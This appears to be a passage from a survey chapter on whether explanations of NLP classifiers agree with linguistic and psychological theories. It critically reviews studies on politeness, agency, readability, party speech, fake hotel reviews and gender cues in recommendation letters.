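The directions of the effects matched the theory, including the difference between "could you" and "can you". Adding the strategies to a classifier that used only word counts raised its accuracy by about four percentage points on Wikipedia, and by about three when it was trained on Wikipedia and tested on requests from Stack Exchange. The gains are modest, probably because word counts already capture "thanks" and "sorry".

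Later theorists have tried to explain why people choose these strategies. According to *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025), recent models treat politeness as a compromise between giving accurate information, making the listener feel good and appearing both kind and honest. Brown and Levinson's list is still the usual starting point for studies of classifiers, because a list of strategies is much easier to compare with a list of cues than these models are.

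Aubakirova and Bansal (2016), in *Interpreting Neural Networks to Improve Politeness Comprehension*, trained a convolutional network on the same requests without giving it any of the strategies. The network had 225 units, each responding to patterns of three, four or five words. They found the requests that activated each unit most strongly and looked for what those requests had in common, rather than averaging attribution scores. Some units responded to compliments, some to thanks and others to direct questions, so the network had learned several of the theory's strategies. One unit grouped "could you" and "would you" with "do you mind" and with requests like "can you delete it again, please?", a combination that was not on the original list.

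Two groups of requests matched nothing on the list. One contained indefinite pronouns, as in "am i missing something here?", and the other contained repeated punctuation, as in "now???". Both kinds of request had below-average ratings (−0.13 and −0.71). Aubakirova and Bansal then gave the new markers to the older type of classifier to see how much of the network's advantage they explained:

| Classifier | Wikipedia | Stack Exchange |
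|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 80.9% | 64.6% |
| With the theory's strategies | 82.6% | 65.2% |
| With the new markers too | 83.8% | 65.7% |
| Neural network | 85.8% | 66.4% |

On Wikipedia, the gap between the older classifier and the network shrank from 3.2 percentage points to 2.0. But Aubakirova and Bansal attribute about half of that improvement to removing five old pronoun markers, so the new markers closed the gap by only about 0.6 points. Even if the test had covered all 2,178 polite and impolite Wikipedia requests, 0.6 points would be about 13 requests, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive. It also shows only that the new markers help predict the ratings, not how much the network relied on them.

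The numbers for repeated punctuation are puzzling. The paper reports that 62% of the requests containing it were in the top quartile, which in the original study meant the most polite quarter. But the average for all these requests was −0.71, so the remaining 38% would have had to average below −1.87, more than two and a half standard deviations below the mean. Aubakirova and Bansal probably counted the least polite quarter instead. They also call these markers "negative politeness" when they mean impoliteness, so a reader who took the label literally would count rude punctuation as support for Brown and Levinson's second category.

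### Politeness in other languages

Brown and Levinson claimed that their strategies were universal. In *TyDIP*, Srinivasan and Choi (2022) tested this on 500 Wikipedia requests in each of nine languages, including Hindi, Korean, Tamil and Hungarian. They used machine translation to find equivalents for the words in 15 of the strategies and averaged the ratings for each strategy, as the English study had done. The results were fairly consistent across languages. For example, "please" was associated with higher ratings in every language except Spanish.

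Two features of the study weaken this result. The translated word lists covered only about 60–70% of the English words, so some of the differences between languages may be translation errors. The choice of raters, on the other hand, could have hidden real differences between languages. Srinivasan and Choi tested applicants on requests that a classifier trained on English politeness ratings had scored as very polite or very impolite, and rejected applicants whose ratings differed too much from the classifier's. People with a different sense of politeness were therefore less likely to become raters. Researchers who knew the language checked the classifier's judgments in four of the nine languages, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The screening may also have raised the same classifier's later agreement with the raters, which averaged 81% of requests.

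*Studying Politeness across Cultures Using English Twitter and Mandarin Weibo* used PoliteLex to compare 5,300 posts from each site. Of the lexicon's 26 categories, 18 correlated significantly with the ratings on at least one site. The correlation for gratitude was almost three times as high on Weibo as on Twitter. But the annotators went through the list of politeness strategies with one of the researchers before rating. A rater who has just learned that thanks are polite may well rate posts with thanks higher, so these ratings are poor evidence for the list.

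Neither of these studies pooled explanations. Havaldar, Pressimone and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Styles across Languages*, did. They collected the Wikipedia snippets in English, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese that Jin and colleagues later used for the FIX benchmark, and had native speakers rate them from rude to polite. They trained a multilingual model to predict the ratings, calculated SHAP scores, and averaged them by PoliteLex category:

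importance(C) = (1/N) Σ s(w, i)

The sum runs over all N occurrences of words in category C, and the scores keep their signs. Summing by category makes it possible to compare languages that share no words.

Thanks and apologies pushed predictions towards "polite" in all four languages, but "please" did so only in Japanese. Words such as "bro" and "mate" pushed predictions towards "polite" in Japanese but towards "rude" in English and Chinese. This conflicts with face theory, which counts signs of shared identity as positive politeness. Havaldar and colleagues suggest that such words may seem too familiar or sarcastic. That makes sense for editors who don't know each other, though friends might react differently.

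Different kinds of text may explain why the result for "please" seems to contradict Srinivasan and Choi. All the requests in *TyDIP* were questions, where "please" often follows "could you". Havaldar and colleagues included every type of sentence, and in one of their rude examples, an editor tells another to "please read the archives". This difference matches the earlier finding that "please" is polite in the middle of a request and impolite at the start. The average for the whole category may combine these two uses, so it doesn't show that "please" has no effect in English.

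Havaldar and colleagues repeated the analysis with a larger model and with a separate model for each language. The directions of the effects were stable, but their sizes changed. The Spanish and Japanese word lists are a weaker point. A language model rated the politeness of a large set of Wikipedia discussions, and the researchers removed any word whose ratings did not correlate with those of its category by at least 0.15. The Spanish word "señala", for instance, was removed from the hedges. Dropping words that behave differently makes a category look more coherent than the theory's original list would have been, and it means the lexicon no longer comes from theory alone.

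### Agency

In psychology, agency means being oriented to goals and able to plan and carry out the actions needed to reach them. BERTAgent is a neural network that gives a text a positive score for agentic language and a negative score for its opposite, such as calling someone lazy. It is not strictly a classifier, because it outputs a score instead of a class. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) used integrated gradients to find which words contributed to its scores.

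They first had to choose a baseline, the uninformative input from which the method starts. They compared four: all zeros, the model's symbol for a hidden word, its symbol for empty space, and the average of the numbers that represent its vocabulary. To judge them, they used two removal tests:

comprehensiveness = | f(x) − f(x without its top-scoring words) |

sufficiency = | f(x) − f(only the top-scoring words of x) |

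Here f is the agency score. Good explanations should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The hidden-word symbol did worst on both tests, but the differences were small. Aghababaei and colleagues chose zeros as the baseline mainly because BERTAgent's output for it was generally closest to zero. The word scores then add up to roughly the agency score of the whole text, which makes them easy to read but not more faithful.

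Three psychologists then judged the explanations of 200 texts. They found that the explanations marked most of the agentic parts but also marked some words by mistake in about 20% of the texts. The test was easier than it sounds because the researchers used only texts with clearly positive or negative agency and left out 22 where at least one psychologist thought BERTAgent had the direction wrong. The psychologists were also judging how plausible the explanations looked after the researchers had removed scores that pointed in the opposite direction from the whole text, combined words like "are not lazy" into one unit, and hidden low scores.

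A comparison with people's highlights was more independent. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to join a collective effort if they believe it can succeed, so effective appeals should contain agentic language. Aghababaei and colleagues used 802 short texts in which people tried to mobilise others for a cause, such as protecting the environment. The writers and 2,347 readers highlighted the passages they thought would work best. Even when people highlighted only a small part of a sentence, the highlighted words had over 40% of the highest agency score possible for the same number of words. Randomly chosen words had about 40% as much agency as the highlighted ones.

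Random words are a weak baseline, however, because many are words like "the" and "of", which few people would highlight and which probably have little agency. Random verbs and nouns, or random phrases of the same length, would be a fairer comparison. The raw scores had also gone through some of the same tidying as before. So the study shows that people tend to highlight agentic words, but not that they chose those words for their agency.

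The comparison with agency theory is even harder to interpret, because BERTAgent's developers generated its training texts from existing agency dictionaries. If a dictionary lists "achieve", many of the training examples will contain that word, and the model is likely to learn it as a cue. Finding it near the top of a pooled list would show that training had worked, but would be little evidence about whether psychologists had chosen the right words. The highlights are free of part of this problem, since the people who made them had no reason to follow the dictionaries.

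The same researchers also tried to build new dictionaries from very little data. They used 336 real or fictitious stories by women about verbal aggression, with labels such as the aggressor's gender and how much fear the writer felt. They deliberately encouraged the classifier to memorise its training data, a problem called overfitting that researchers normally try to prevent. They trained it on all the stories, keeping none for testing, until it got every label right. They then used integrated gradients to find the words that distinguished each class.

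Many of the words make sense, such as "brother" and "husband" for a male aggressor, and "scare" and "afraid" for high fear. But "pizza" was among the top 20 words for high fear, for an unknown aggressor and for high sexual objectification, and may have come from just one or two stories. A classifier that can memorise 336 stories could probably memorise random labels too, and integrated gradients would still produce a list of words for each class. The lists are reasonable suggestions for a new dictionary, but someone would need to test each word on new stories before treating it as a finding about fear or objectification.

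### Reading difficulty

For decades, readability formulas have estimated difficulty from simple features such as the length of words and sentences. In *Analyzing Traditional and Neural Approaches to Multilingual Readability Assessment*, Wong and Tanner (2026) asked whether transformers, the neural networks behind BERT and most current language models, pick up the same features when they learn to predict reading level. They used 9,685 sentences in Arabic, English, French, Hindi and Russian that people had rated from A1 (easiest) to C2 (hardest) on a six-level scale for language learners.

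They began with three simple types of classifier whose inputs were explicit features, such as the number of characters or adjectives. They pooled the absolute SHAP scores for each feature, then averaged its rank over the three classifiers, because the scores were on different scales. Sentence length and word length came near the top in every language, and both pushed towards harder levels. In English, the age at which people usually learn a word did too. A high proportion of different words pushed towards easier levels, but mainly because short sentences repeat fewer words.

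A transformer has no input called "number of characters", so SHAP can't be used to look up that feature's score. Wong and Tanner therefore used a method called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. For sentence length, it works like this:

1. Take the 100 sentences with the most characters and 100 random sentences.
2. Run them through the transformer and record the numbers that represent each sentence at one of its 12 layers.
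3. Train a simple linear classifier to tell the two sets apart. Its weights define a direction v, which leads from ordinary sentences to long ones.
4. For each test sentence, calculate whether a small step in that direction would raise the probability of a given level.

The result is a proportion:

TCAV = (sentences of level k for which ∇P(k) · v > 0) / (sentences of level k)

The gradient ∇P(k) shows how the probability of level k changes as the sentence's numbers change. If a step towards "long" raises the probability of C2 for 80 out of 100 C2 sentences, the score is 0.80. If the step makes no consistent difference, the score should be about 0.5. Wong and Tanner repeated the procedure with at least 500 random sets for each feature.

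The linear classifier's accuracy (step 3) shows whether the transformer's numbers contain information about length, while the TCAV score (step 4) shows whether changing that information would change the predicted level.

In four of the five languages, at least one transformer agreed with the simple classifiers. Directions for more characters, longer words and more nouns generally made C2 more probable and A1 less probable, while the direction for a high proportion of different words had the opposite effect. Wong and Tanner conclude that transformers had learned the same features that readability researchers already trusted.

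Wong and Tanner tested ten transformers, a multilingual one and a specialised one for each language, but only four showed a clear pattern: the specialised models for English, French and Russian, and the multilingual model for Hindi. In each of the four, the pattern appeared in only three to six of the 12 layers. They chose these layers by looking for a consistent pattern, which makes agreement easier to find. They also trained each transformer only once, so another training run might give different layers or a different winner.

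The ten features for each language also overlap, so they are not ten independent tests. Long sentences have more nouns, prepositions and punctuation, so the 100 sentences with the most nouns probably include many of the 100 longest. Seven of the top ten English features depend on length in this way. Much of the agreement may come from the single cue that long sentences are hard. Word length and the age at which people learn a word are better evidence that the transformers had learned more than sentence length.

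Arabic was the exception. The linear classifiers told the two sets of sentences apart with 90–98% accuracy, but the directions had no consistent effect on the predicted level in either Arabic transformer. A study that stopped at step 3 would have reported strong agreement with readability theory.

Wong and Tanner suggest that Arabic word structure may be responsible. Arabic builds many words by fitting vowels and other elements around a root of consonants, so character counts may be a weaker measure of difficulty. The simple classifiers did worse in Arabic than in the other languages, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested it. The data could also be responsible, because the researchers drew the long and random Arabic sentences from a pool that included a second collection of school materials. If most of the longest sentences came from one of the two sources, the linear classifier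 may have learned to recognise the source instead of length. This is only a possibility, since they had enlarged the English pool in a similar way and still found a clear pattern in one model.

### Political speech

Parliamentary records show which party a speaker belonged to, so party labels don't depend on anyone's judgment of language. Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023), in *Class Explanations*, trained a BERT classifier to tell speeches by Sweden's Social Democrats from speeches by the conservative Moderates. They first removed most references to parties and politicians because these would have made the task too easy. The classifier was right about 80% of the time on the 2,000 speeches they used for explanations. Two people who tried the task on 100 speeches got 58% and 56% right, hardly better than guessing.

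The classifier must therefore have used cues that people miss. Saynova and colleagues distinguish topical words, such as "unemployed", from common words that one party uses slightly more often than the other, such as "also". Submodular pick, the method that comes with LIME, mixed the two. Its top-ranked explanation included "is", "the", "as" and "we", along with "NATO membership".

To separate the two kinds, they ran LIME on every correctly classified speech, kept the ten words with the largest scores in each, and grouped these words by party. They then ordered each party's list in two ways. The first divides a word's total score by the number of times it occurs in all the speeches, including those where LIME left it out of the top ten. This pushes "the" to the bottom and keeps a common word from ranking high because of one unusual text. The second takes the numbers that represent each word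 in a general Swedish language model and orders the words along the direction in which they differ most. For these speeches, that direction ran from political terms to everyday words.

Both orderings ranked topical words highest. These included "employment tax credit" and "benefits dependency" for the Moderates, and "labour market policy" and "youth unemployment" for the Social Democrats. Political scientists describe the main division in Swedish politics as one over taxes and employment, so Saynova and colleagues take these rankings as a sign that the method works. They also read the words in context and found that "labour market policy" came up in calls for more government measures, as one would expect from Social Democrats.

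"Tax increases" was near the top of the list for the Moderates, and "tax cuts" was near the top for the Social Democrats, presumably because each party was attacking the other's policies. If the cues had been compared with a simple lexicon that listed "tax cuts" as a phrase of the right, that phrase would have counted as a cue in the wrong direction. Some references to opponents also remained after the clean-up, including "left-wing government" for the Moderates and "moderate-led" for the Social Democrats. These identify a speaker's party very well but are weak evidence of ideology.

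The second ordering has another drawback. It shows which cues are political, but it ignores LIME's scores once LIME has chosen the words, so a word can top the list even if it barely affected the classifier.

Saynova and colleagues used the same ordering to divide the 2,000 speeches into two groups. The classifier was right about 88% of the 211 speeches whose explanations contained mostly topical words, and about 79% of the other 1,789. The gap is probably not due to chance, but it doesn't prove that topical cues are more reliable, because speeches about taxes may be easier to classify. Everyday words dominated the explanation in almost nine out of ten speeches, so a list of policy terms, though more useful to a political scientist, leaves out most of what influenced this classifier.

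Pooling produced even less in Austria. In *Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations*, Sulollari, Karan and Roth (2026) trained BERT on 88,219 speeches by members of nine parties between 1996 and 2018. They kept each person's speeches together so that the classifier could not succeed by recognising an individual's style. It did poorly on single speeches, with an F1 of about 0.6 for the larger parties and less than 0.2 for the two smallest. But when they averaged the probabilities over all of a speaker's speeches and left out the 10% of speakers who had spoken least, it identified the right party for 88.6% of the rest.

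They also tried SHAP and a variant of integrated gradients, but report that these "failed to provide meaningful insights". They give no examples, so we can't tell whether the scores were unstable, highest for common words or just hard to interpret. The methods may have failed because each speech contained only weak evidence. Averaging probabilities over hundreds of speeches can combine many small hints, even if no single word stands out. Other researchers may have got similar results and not reported them, which would make pooled explanations look more successful in the literature than they are.

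Sulollari and colleagues learned more from the classifier's mistakes. The classifier confused parties' speeches more often when they governed together, and parties in opposition came to sound less like those in government. Of the 22 Social Democrats it assigned to the wrong party, 19 went to the conservative People's Party, and many of them had served as ministers or entered parliament while the two parties were in coalition. Members who changed parties usually began to sound like their new colleagues only after the switch. The classifier can reveal these patterns of similarity between parties without showing which words are responsible.

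### How independent were the labels?

The cases differ in how easily the theory could have influenced the labels or the training texts:

| Case | Source of the labels or texts | Possible influence of the theory |
|---|---|---|
| Political speech | Parliamentary records | None |
| Reading difficulty | People's ratings of sentences | Raters may use length as a rule of thumb |
| Politeness in English requests | Crowd workers' ratings | Raters may share popular ideas about politeness |
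| Politeness in nine languages | Raters screened with a classifier trained on English | Raters with other norms were less likely to pass |
| Politeness on Twitter and Weibo | Raters who had reviewed the strategies | Direct |
| Agency | Texts generated from agency dictionaries | Direct |

A good test needs specific predictions as well as labels that are independent of the theory. Party membership does not depend on any theory of language, but the prediction that taxes and employment would matter was so broad that most lists of Swedish political terms would have fitted it. The word lists for agency were detailed, but they had already shaped the training data, so the comparison was not independent.

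The English politeness studies come closest to having both a theory that predicts a direction for each strategy (face theory) and ratings from people who didn't have to identify the strategies (crowd workers). This probably helped the studies produce clear surprises, such as the finding that "please" sounds rude at the start of a request.

Face theory also predicts that people with more power will be less polite. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues tested this by comparing their classifier's politeness scores with elections on Wikipedia. Polite editors were more likely to win positions of authority, and they became less polite after winning. The raters could not have built this result into the labels, because they were picturing a co-worker rather than a Wikipedia editor.

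## What should be made of a cue that no theory predicted?

Suppose "source" ranks high as a cue for "polite", although politeness theory has no category for it. It could be a shortcut, if most requests with "source" came from one unusually friendly discussion page. It could be a stand-in for a pattern the theory already covers, if people mostly use the word in requests like "Could you add a source?" It could reflect a pattern the theory lacks, such as asking for evidence instead of telling people they are wrong. Or the explanation method could be wrong, giving the word a high score although the classifier hardly uses it.

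Only a missing pattern would be news to a linguist. (The indefinite pronouns in Wikipedia requests may be one.) Four tests help to tell the explanations apart:

1. **Read the word in context.** Take random texts that contain it, from both classes, and look for what they have in common.
2. **Swap it for an equivalent.** Replace "source" with "reference" and run the classifier again.
3. **Retrain without it.** Remove the word from all the texts, train a new classifier, and compare the accuracy on new texts.
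4. **Try data collected differently.** Use another website, other writers or other raters.

Each explanation predicts a different set of results:

| | In context | Equivalent word | Retraining | Different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | Texts share an origin | Output changes | Accuracy falls on similar data but may rise elsewhere | Word stops predicting the label |
| Stand-in | Texts share a phrase or habit that the theory covers | Little change, if the classifier reads whole phrases | Little change, if it can see the rest of the phrase | Pattern still predicts the label |
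| Missing pattern | Texts share a use that the theory doesn't cover | Little change, unless the exact wording matters | Accuracy falls, unless other words carry the same information | Pattern still predicts the label |
| Method error | Texts share nothing relevant | No change, even with an unrelated word | No change | Score stays high, but the word doesn't predict the label |

The conditions in the table matter when interpreting word swaps. Replacing "could you" with "can you" keeps the meaning but makes a request less polite, so a good politeness classifier should respond to the swap. If the output doesn't change when "reference" replaces "source", the classifier may have learned a general pattern or may be ignoring the word. Deleting the word or inserting an unrelated one helps to tell which.

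### Finding shortcuts automatically

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, combined two of these tests into an automatic procedure, mainly for sentiment classifiers. They pool attention scores over a collection of reviews and subtract a penalty from each word's score:

penalty(w) = λ / log(1 + number of occurrences of w)

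With λ = 1, a word that occurs once loses 1.44 and a word that occurs 100 times loses 0.22, so a rare word is less likely to reach the top by luck.

They then run the same classifier on a second collection and look for words that rank much higher in one collection than in the other. "Spielberg", for example, might matter in film reviews but not in restaurant reviews. But "delicious" shows the reverse difference, and it is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive. The program therefore replaces each suspicious word with synonyms and measures how much the classifier's accuracy changes. A large change suggests a shortcut. For example, the label for a complaint about a product that failed to keep bread fresh changed from negative to positive when "loaf" replaced one "bread". The label for a review of a remote control changed from positive to negative when "ipod" replaced "iPhone".

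Some of these changes may come from poor substitutes, since "keep loaf I made fresh" is not normal English and an iPod is a different product from an iPhone. The procedure also classifies important words only as genuine or spurious, which leaves no place for stand-ins. The final lists of shortcuts include "ambiance" and "tastes", which express neither praise nor blame. But customers may often use them in phrases like "great ambiance", and if so, calling them shortcuts would miss why they help predict sentiment.

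### "Problems" in positive reviews

In Amazon reviews, the word "problems" predicts that the customer is happy. Qu, Arguello and Wang studied words like this in five product categories in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (2024). For each category, they trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per word, on 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. All five classifiers had an F1 of at least 0.90 on new reviews.

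The word makes sense in context, because happy customers write "no more problems" and "without any problems". The classifiers used only single words and ignored stop words, which usually include "no". The negation was therefore probably missing from their input, leaving "problems" to represent the whole phrase.

"Fit" is a less obvious case. It predicts negative reviews of car products because people mention fit mostly when something doesn't fit, and rarely praise a part just for fitting. A reader has to know this to understand the cue.

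Qu and colleagues wrote a program that finds relevant phrases by starting with the word and adding its neighbours, up to five on each side, until a language model gives a probability above 0.8 that the phrase expresses the chosen sentiment. It then selects phrases that are common and different from each other. This method can produce plausible phrases for either sentiment. For "problems", it also found negative phrases such as "problems with" and "problems since". A firmer test would count how many of the positive reviews with "problems" contain a negation, and check whether the word still predicts positive reviews among those without one.

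The researchers also tested 300 people on puzzling words, using only words whose removal significantly lowered a classifier's performance. When people without help guessed whether a word was a cue for a positive or negative review, they were right half of the time, as they would be by chance. People did best when they saw a chart of how often the word occurred in positive and negative reviews, together with either example reviews or phrases. The chart alone improved people's guesses, but they didn't find it significantly more helpful or trustworthy than no help.

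Participants also had to decide whether the classifier should treat the word as strong evidence, and the correct answer was always yes. The study therefore can't show whether the same tools help people reject shortcuts, and the tools might even make shortcuts more convincing.

### "Chicago" in fake reviews

The word "Chicago" predicts that a review of a Chicago hotel is fake. Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) first reported this in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*. They paid crowd workers a dollar each to write 400 positive reviews of 20 Chicago hotels and compared these with 400 five-star TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. Three students who judged some of the reviews were right 53% to 62% of the time, while the best classifier was right almost 90% of the time. "Chicago" was first on that classifier's list of cues for fakes.

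At least two explanations would interest a psychologist. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, suggest that people who only imagine a stay name the city instead of specific places. "Chicago" would then reflect a pattern already known from reality monitoring theory, which holds that real memories contain more sensory and spatial detail than invented ones. Words like "bathroom", "floor" and "location" did predict genuine reviews. Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, suggest instead that people writing fake reviews promote the brand by repeating the hotel's full name, which often includes the city.

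Qu, Guo and Wang developed a general method for such puzzles, which they call conjecture-then-validate. They used an enlarged version of the data, with 800 genuine and 800 fake reviews, both positive and negative:

1. Divide the reviews into ten parts, or folds, and train ten logistic regressions, each on nine of the parts.
2. Keep the words that are among the strongest cues in all ten. This left 16 words for genuine reviews and 14 for fakes.
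3. Give the 30 words to a language model and ask what patterns of language they might reflect.
4. Test whether the patterns help to detect fakes.

Four language models produced nine patterns between them. Four of the patterns describe genuine reviews, such as mentioning local landmarks ("river", "Michigan") or measurable features of the room ("small", "floor"), and the other five describe fake reviews, such as using prominent place or brand names ("Chicago", "millennium") or building a story around family roles ("husband", "vacation").

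The words came from the weights the classifiers use, not from pooled attribution scores, so they can't be errors of an explanation method. But this leaves open how well the approach would work on a list pooled from a neural network. If such a list included some words by mistake, a language model could probably produce a pattern for them too.

Surviving all ten folds is also a weaker requirement than it sounds, because any two training sets share eight ninths of their reviews.

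### Do the nine patterns detect fakes?

In the first test, each language model classified all 1,600 reviews, once with the patterns in its instructions and once without:

| Model | Accuracy without patterns | Accuracy with patterns | F1 without patterns | F1 with patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.1% | 67.8% | 0.509 | 0.582 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 66.9% | 69.6% | 0.594 | 0.658 |
| Nova Pro | 55.1% | 59.6% | 0.302 | 0.411 |
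| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.9% | 66.0% | 0.501 | 0.555 |

All four models improved, but the improvement looks larger in F1 than in accuracy. With the patterns, the models labeled more reviews as fake. Haiku 4.5 caught 58% of the fakes instead of 48%, while the share of reviews it labeled fake that really were fake fell from 77% to 75%. All four models stayed far behind the logistic regression, which had an F1 of 0.88 using single words.

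Perhaps any advice about fake reviews would have helped. A second test makes this unlikely. Qu and colleagues also had Haiku 4.5 suggest patterns from its prior knowledge alone, and from 60 sample reviews:

| Source of the patterns | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No patterns | 66.9% | 0.594 |
| Prior knowledge | 59.9% | 0.575 |
| 60 sample reviews | 62.7% | 0.556 |
| 30 predictive words | 69.6% | 0.658 |

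Patterns from the other two sources did worse than no patterns, so the content of the advice matters. But the comparison gives the predictive words an unfair advantage, because they summarise all 1,600 labelled reviews, including the ones Haiku 4.5 then classified. The other patterns drew on 60 labelled reviews or none. A fairer test would find the patterns in one set of reviews and have Haiku 4.5 classify another.

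Several of the patterns were not new, either. Guidelines that Lai and colleagues had compiled from earlier papers already listed "husband" and "vacation" as signs of fakes and "small" and "bathroom" as signs of genuine reviews. The language models' training data may have included these papers. If so, the 30 words may have prompted the models to repeat published findings that they didn't produce without a hint.

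### From Chicago to other cities

For the third test, Qu and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the Chicago reviews and applied them to 480 reviews of hotels in Houston, New York and Los Angeles, half of them fake. They needed a number for how well each review r fits each pattern p, so they asked another language model, Gemma 7B, how likely it would be to write that review if told to follow the pattern:

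P(r | p) = Π P(wᵢ | p, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The product runs over the words of the review, and each factor is the probability of the next word, given the pattern and the words so far. The results were:

| Features | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 74.0% | 0.836 | 0.596 | 0.696 |
| Patterns | 71.7% | 0.669 | 0.858 | 0.752 |
| Both | 77.9% | 0.860 | 0.667 | 0.751 |

The paper concludes that the patterns transfer better than the words, but that depends on the measure. Using the words, the classifier caught 143 of the 240 fakes and wrongly flagged 28 genuine reviews. Using the patterns, it caught 206 fakes but wrongly flagged 102 genuine reviews, so it made more mistakes overall. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged reviews that were fake, with recall, the share of fakes that were flagged. Calling every review fake would already give an F1 of 0.667.

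The combination is more impressive. It classified 374 reviews correctly, compared with 355 for the words alone, so the pattern scores helped. It is less clear that they helped by measuring the patterns they are named after. If each word has an average probability of 0.1, a review of 50 words gets a score of about 10⁻⁵⁰ and one of 100 words gets about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, whatever the pattern. The scores therefore depend heavily on a review's length and on how predictable its wording is. Ott and colleagues had matched the lengths of their genuine and fake reviews, but the fakes may still be more predictable. The obvious control is to repeat the test with nine irrelevant patterns, such as "mentions the weather", but Qu and colleagues don't report one.

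They report that city names are among the strongest cues for fakes in the other three cities. The cue is therefore not specific to Chicago, which supports a general pattern of naming the city in fakes.

### An artefact of how the fakes were written?

Crowd workers also wrote the fakes for the other three cities, so a habit of crowd workers could transfer along with the patterns. The instructions for the original Chicago reviews make this a serious possibility. Ott and colleagues gave each worker a hotel's name and website, asked for a fake review on behalf of its marketing department, and warned that they would reject reviews written for the wrong hotel. Workers who wanted the one-dollar payment therefore had a good reason to name the hotel, and one fake begins "My husband and I stayed at the James Chicago Hotel for our anniversary". Real guests have less reason to name it because they write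 on the hotel's own page.

If that is the reason, "Chicago" is a shortcut. The tests from the start of this section could help decide whether it is. Researchers could count how often "Chicago" occurs as part of a hotel's name. Frequent use in names would fit both the branding explanation and the effect of the instructions, while sentences like "You made Chicago a wonderful stay!" would better fit an imagined visit. To separate branding from the instructions, researchers could collect new fake reviews without the threat of rejection, or study fakes that businesses had posted.

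Li, Ott and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a General Rule for Identifying Deceptive Opinion Spam*, had already changed who wrote the fake reviews. They asked 14 hotel employees to write positive fakes about their own hotels and negative ones about their biggest local competitors. The positive fakes had plenty of spatial detail, presumably because employees know the building, but the negative ones lacked it. At least two of the nine patterns, those on local landmarks and room features, link such detail to genuine reviews, so they would probably fail on employees' fakes about their own hotels. Exaggerated sentiment and frequent use of "I" were more reliable cues across writers.

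A classifier could also tell employees' fakes from crowd workers' fakes with 76% accuracy, so the two groups write differently. A classifier trained on single words from the Chicago hotel reviews correctly classified 79.9% of New York hotel reviews and 78.5% of restaurant reviews, but only 55.0% of doctor reviews. Transfer to a second city is therefore an easier test than transfer to reviews of doctors. The employees, like the crowd workers, wrote their fakes on request, and Li and colleagues warn that people may lie differently when a researcher has asked them to.

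### Do the patterns help people?

Lai and colleagues trained people to spot fakes, using guidelines or examples from a classifier, but the trainees reached only about 60% accuracy, compared with 86% for a simple classifier. Highlighting words during the task raised people's accuracy to over 70%.

Qu and colleagues report that, in an experiment with 220 people, those who had seen the patterns were significantly better at spotting fake reviews on their own than those who had seen only the predictive words. They also interviewed eight people who had judged reviews with both kinds of explanation. The words alone confused all eight, who tried to invent reasons for them. With the patterns, they started to look for broader habits of writing, but seven accepted mainly the patterns that matched what they already believed about fake reviews.

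These results don't show that the patterns explain why the words work, because people could also do better by learning crowd workers' habits. If readers accept only what fits their beliefs, their approval is a poor test of a pattern that no theory predicted.

### Gender cues in recommendation letters

In *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026) relied mainly on retraining. They had 8,992 letters for applicants to a US training programme in anaesthesiology, 69% of them for men. They replaced the applicants' names with placeholders and changed all male words to female ones, such as "he" to "she". A classifier that had been almost perfect before the change was right 63% of the time after it.

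That is lower than the 69% accuracy the classifier would get by labelling every applicant male, but it had learned something, because it labelled 40% of the women's letters as women's, compared with 26% of the men's.

The researchers looked for the remaining cues by calculating SHAP scores for each letter and averaging the signed scores for each word. They ignored words that occurred fewer than 20 times, but a word could still qualify by appearing in about 0.2% of the letters. They took the top ten nouns, verbs and adjectives for each gender. "Humanitarian", "delightful" and "children" pointed to women, and "military", "combat" and "humble" to men. For Llama 2, the largest of their three models, they used only 100 letters to save computation, so its averages are much less certain.

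They masked the selected words and retrained the classifiers. For comparison, they did the same with words chosen by TF-IDF, a measure based on word frequencies, which needs no classifier. F1 here is the average for the two genders:

| Words masked | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3%, F1 0.577 | 61.0%, F1 0.553 | 61.2%, F1 0.561 |
| Chosen by SHAP | 59.7%, F1 0.550 | 58.5%, F1 0.550 | 69.0%, F1 0.408 |
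| Chosen by TF-IDF | 61.0%, F1 0.563 | 55.5%, F1 0.530 | 68.5%, F1 0.407 |

The large fall in F1 for Llama 2 is misleading. The model's accuracy rose to 69.0%, and its results match those of a classifier that calls every applicant male, so retraining may have failed. For the two smaller models, the effects were modest, and SHAP had no consistent advantage over counting words. Alexander and colleagues also don't report a test in which they masked random words, so some of the fall may come from damage to the text.

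They also masked single words, one at a time, in letters that DistilBERT had classified correctly before the cues were removed and wrongly afterwards. Masking "leadership" changed the prediction from male to female about nine times and from female to male three times, which suggests that the word pushes towards "male". Yet "leadership" is more typical of the women's letters, as are "research" and "support". The classifier may use these words in combination with others, or the mask itself may push towards "female", since masking nine of the ten TF-IDF words in this test had an effect in that direction. Masking random words would help to decide between these explanations.

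The placeholder "identifier", which had replaced some of the names, was among the words most typical of women's letters. This could be a by-product of the software that removed the names, or it could reflect a real difference in how often writers use an applicant's name. Reading some of the original letters would probably show which.

None of the four tests can show whether other cues reflect what applicants had done, as "military" and "combat" may, or how writers see women, as "delightful" may. A classifier can use both kinds of word in the same way, but masking words like "military" hides experience that an applicant may want the programme to know about.

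## Does agreement show that the theory is true?

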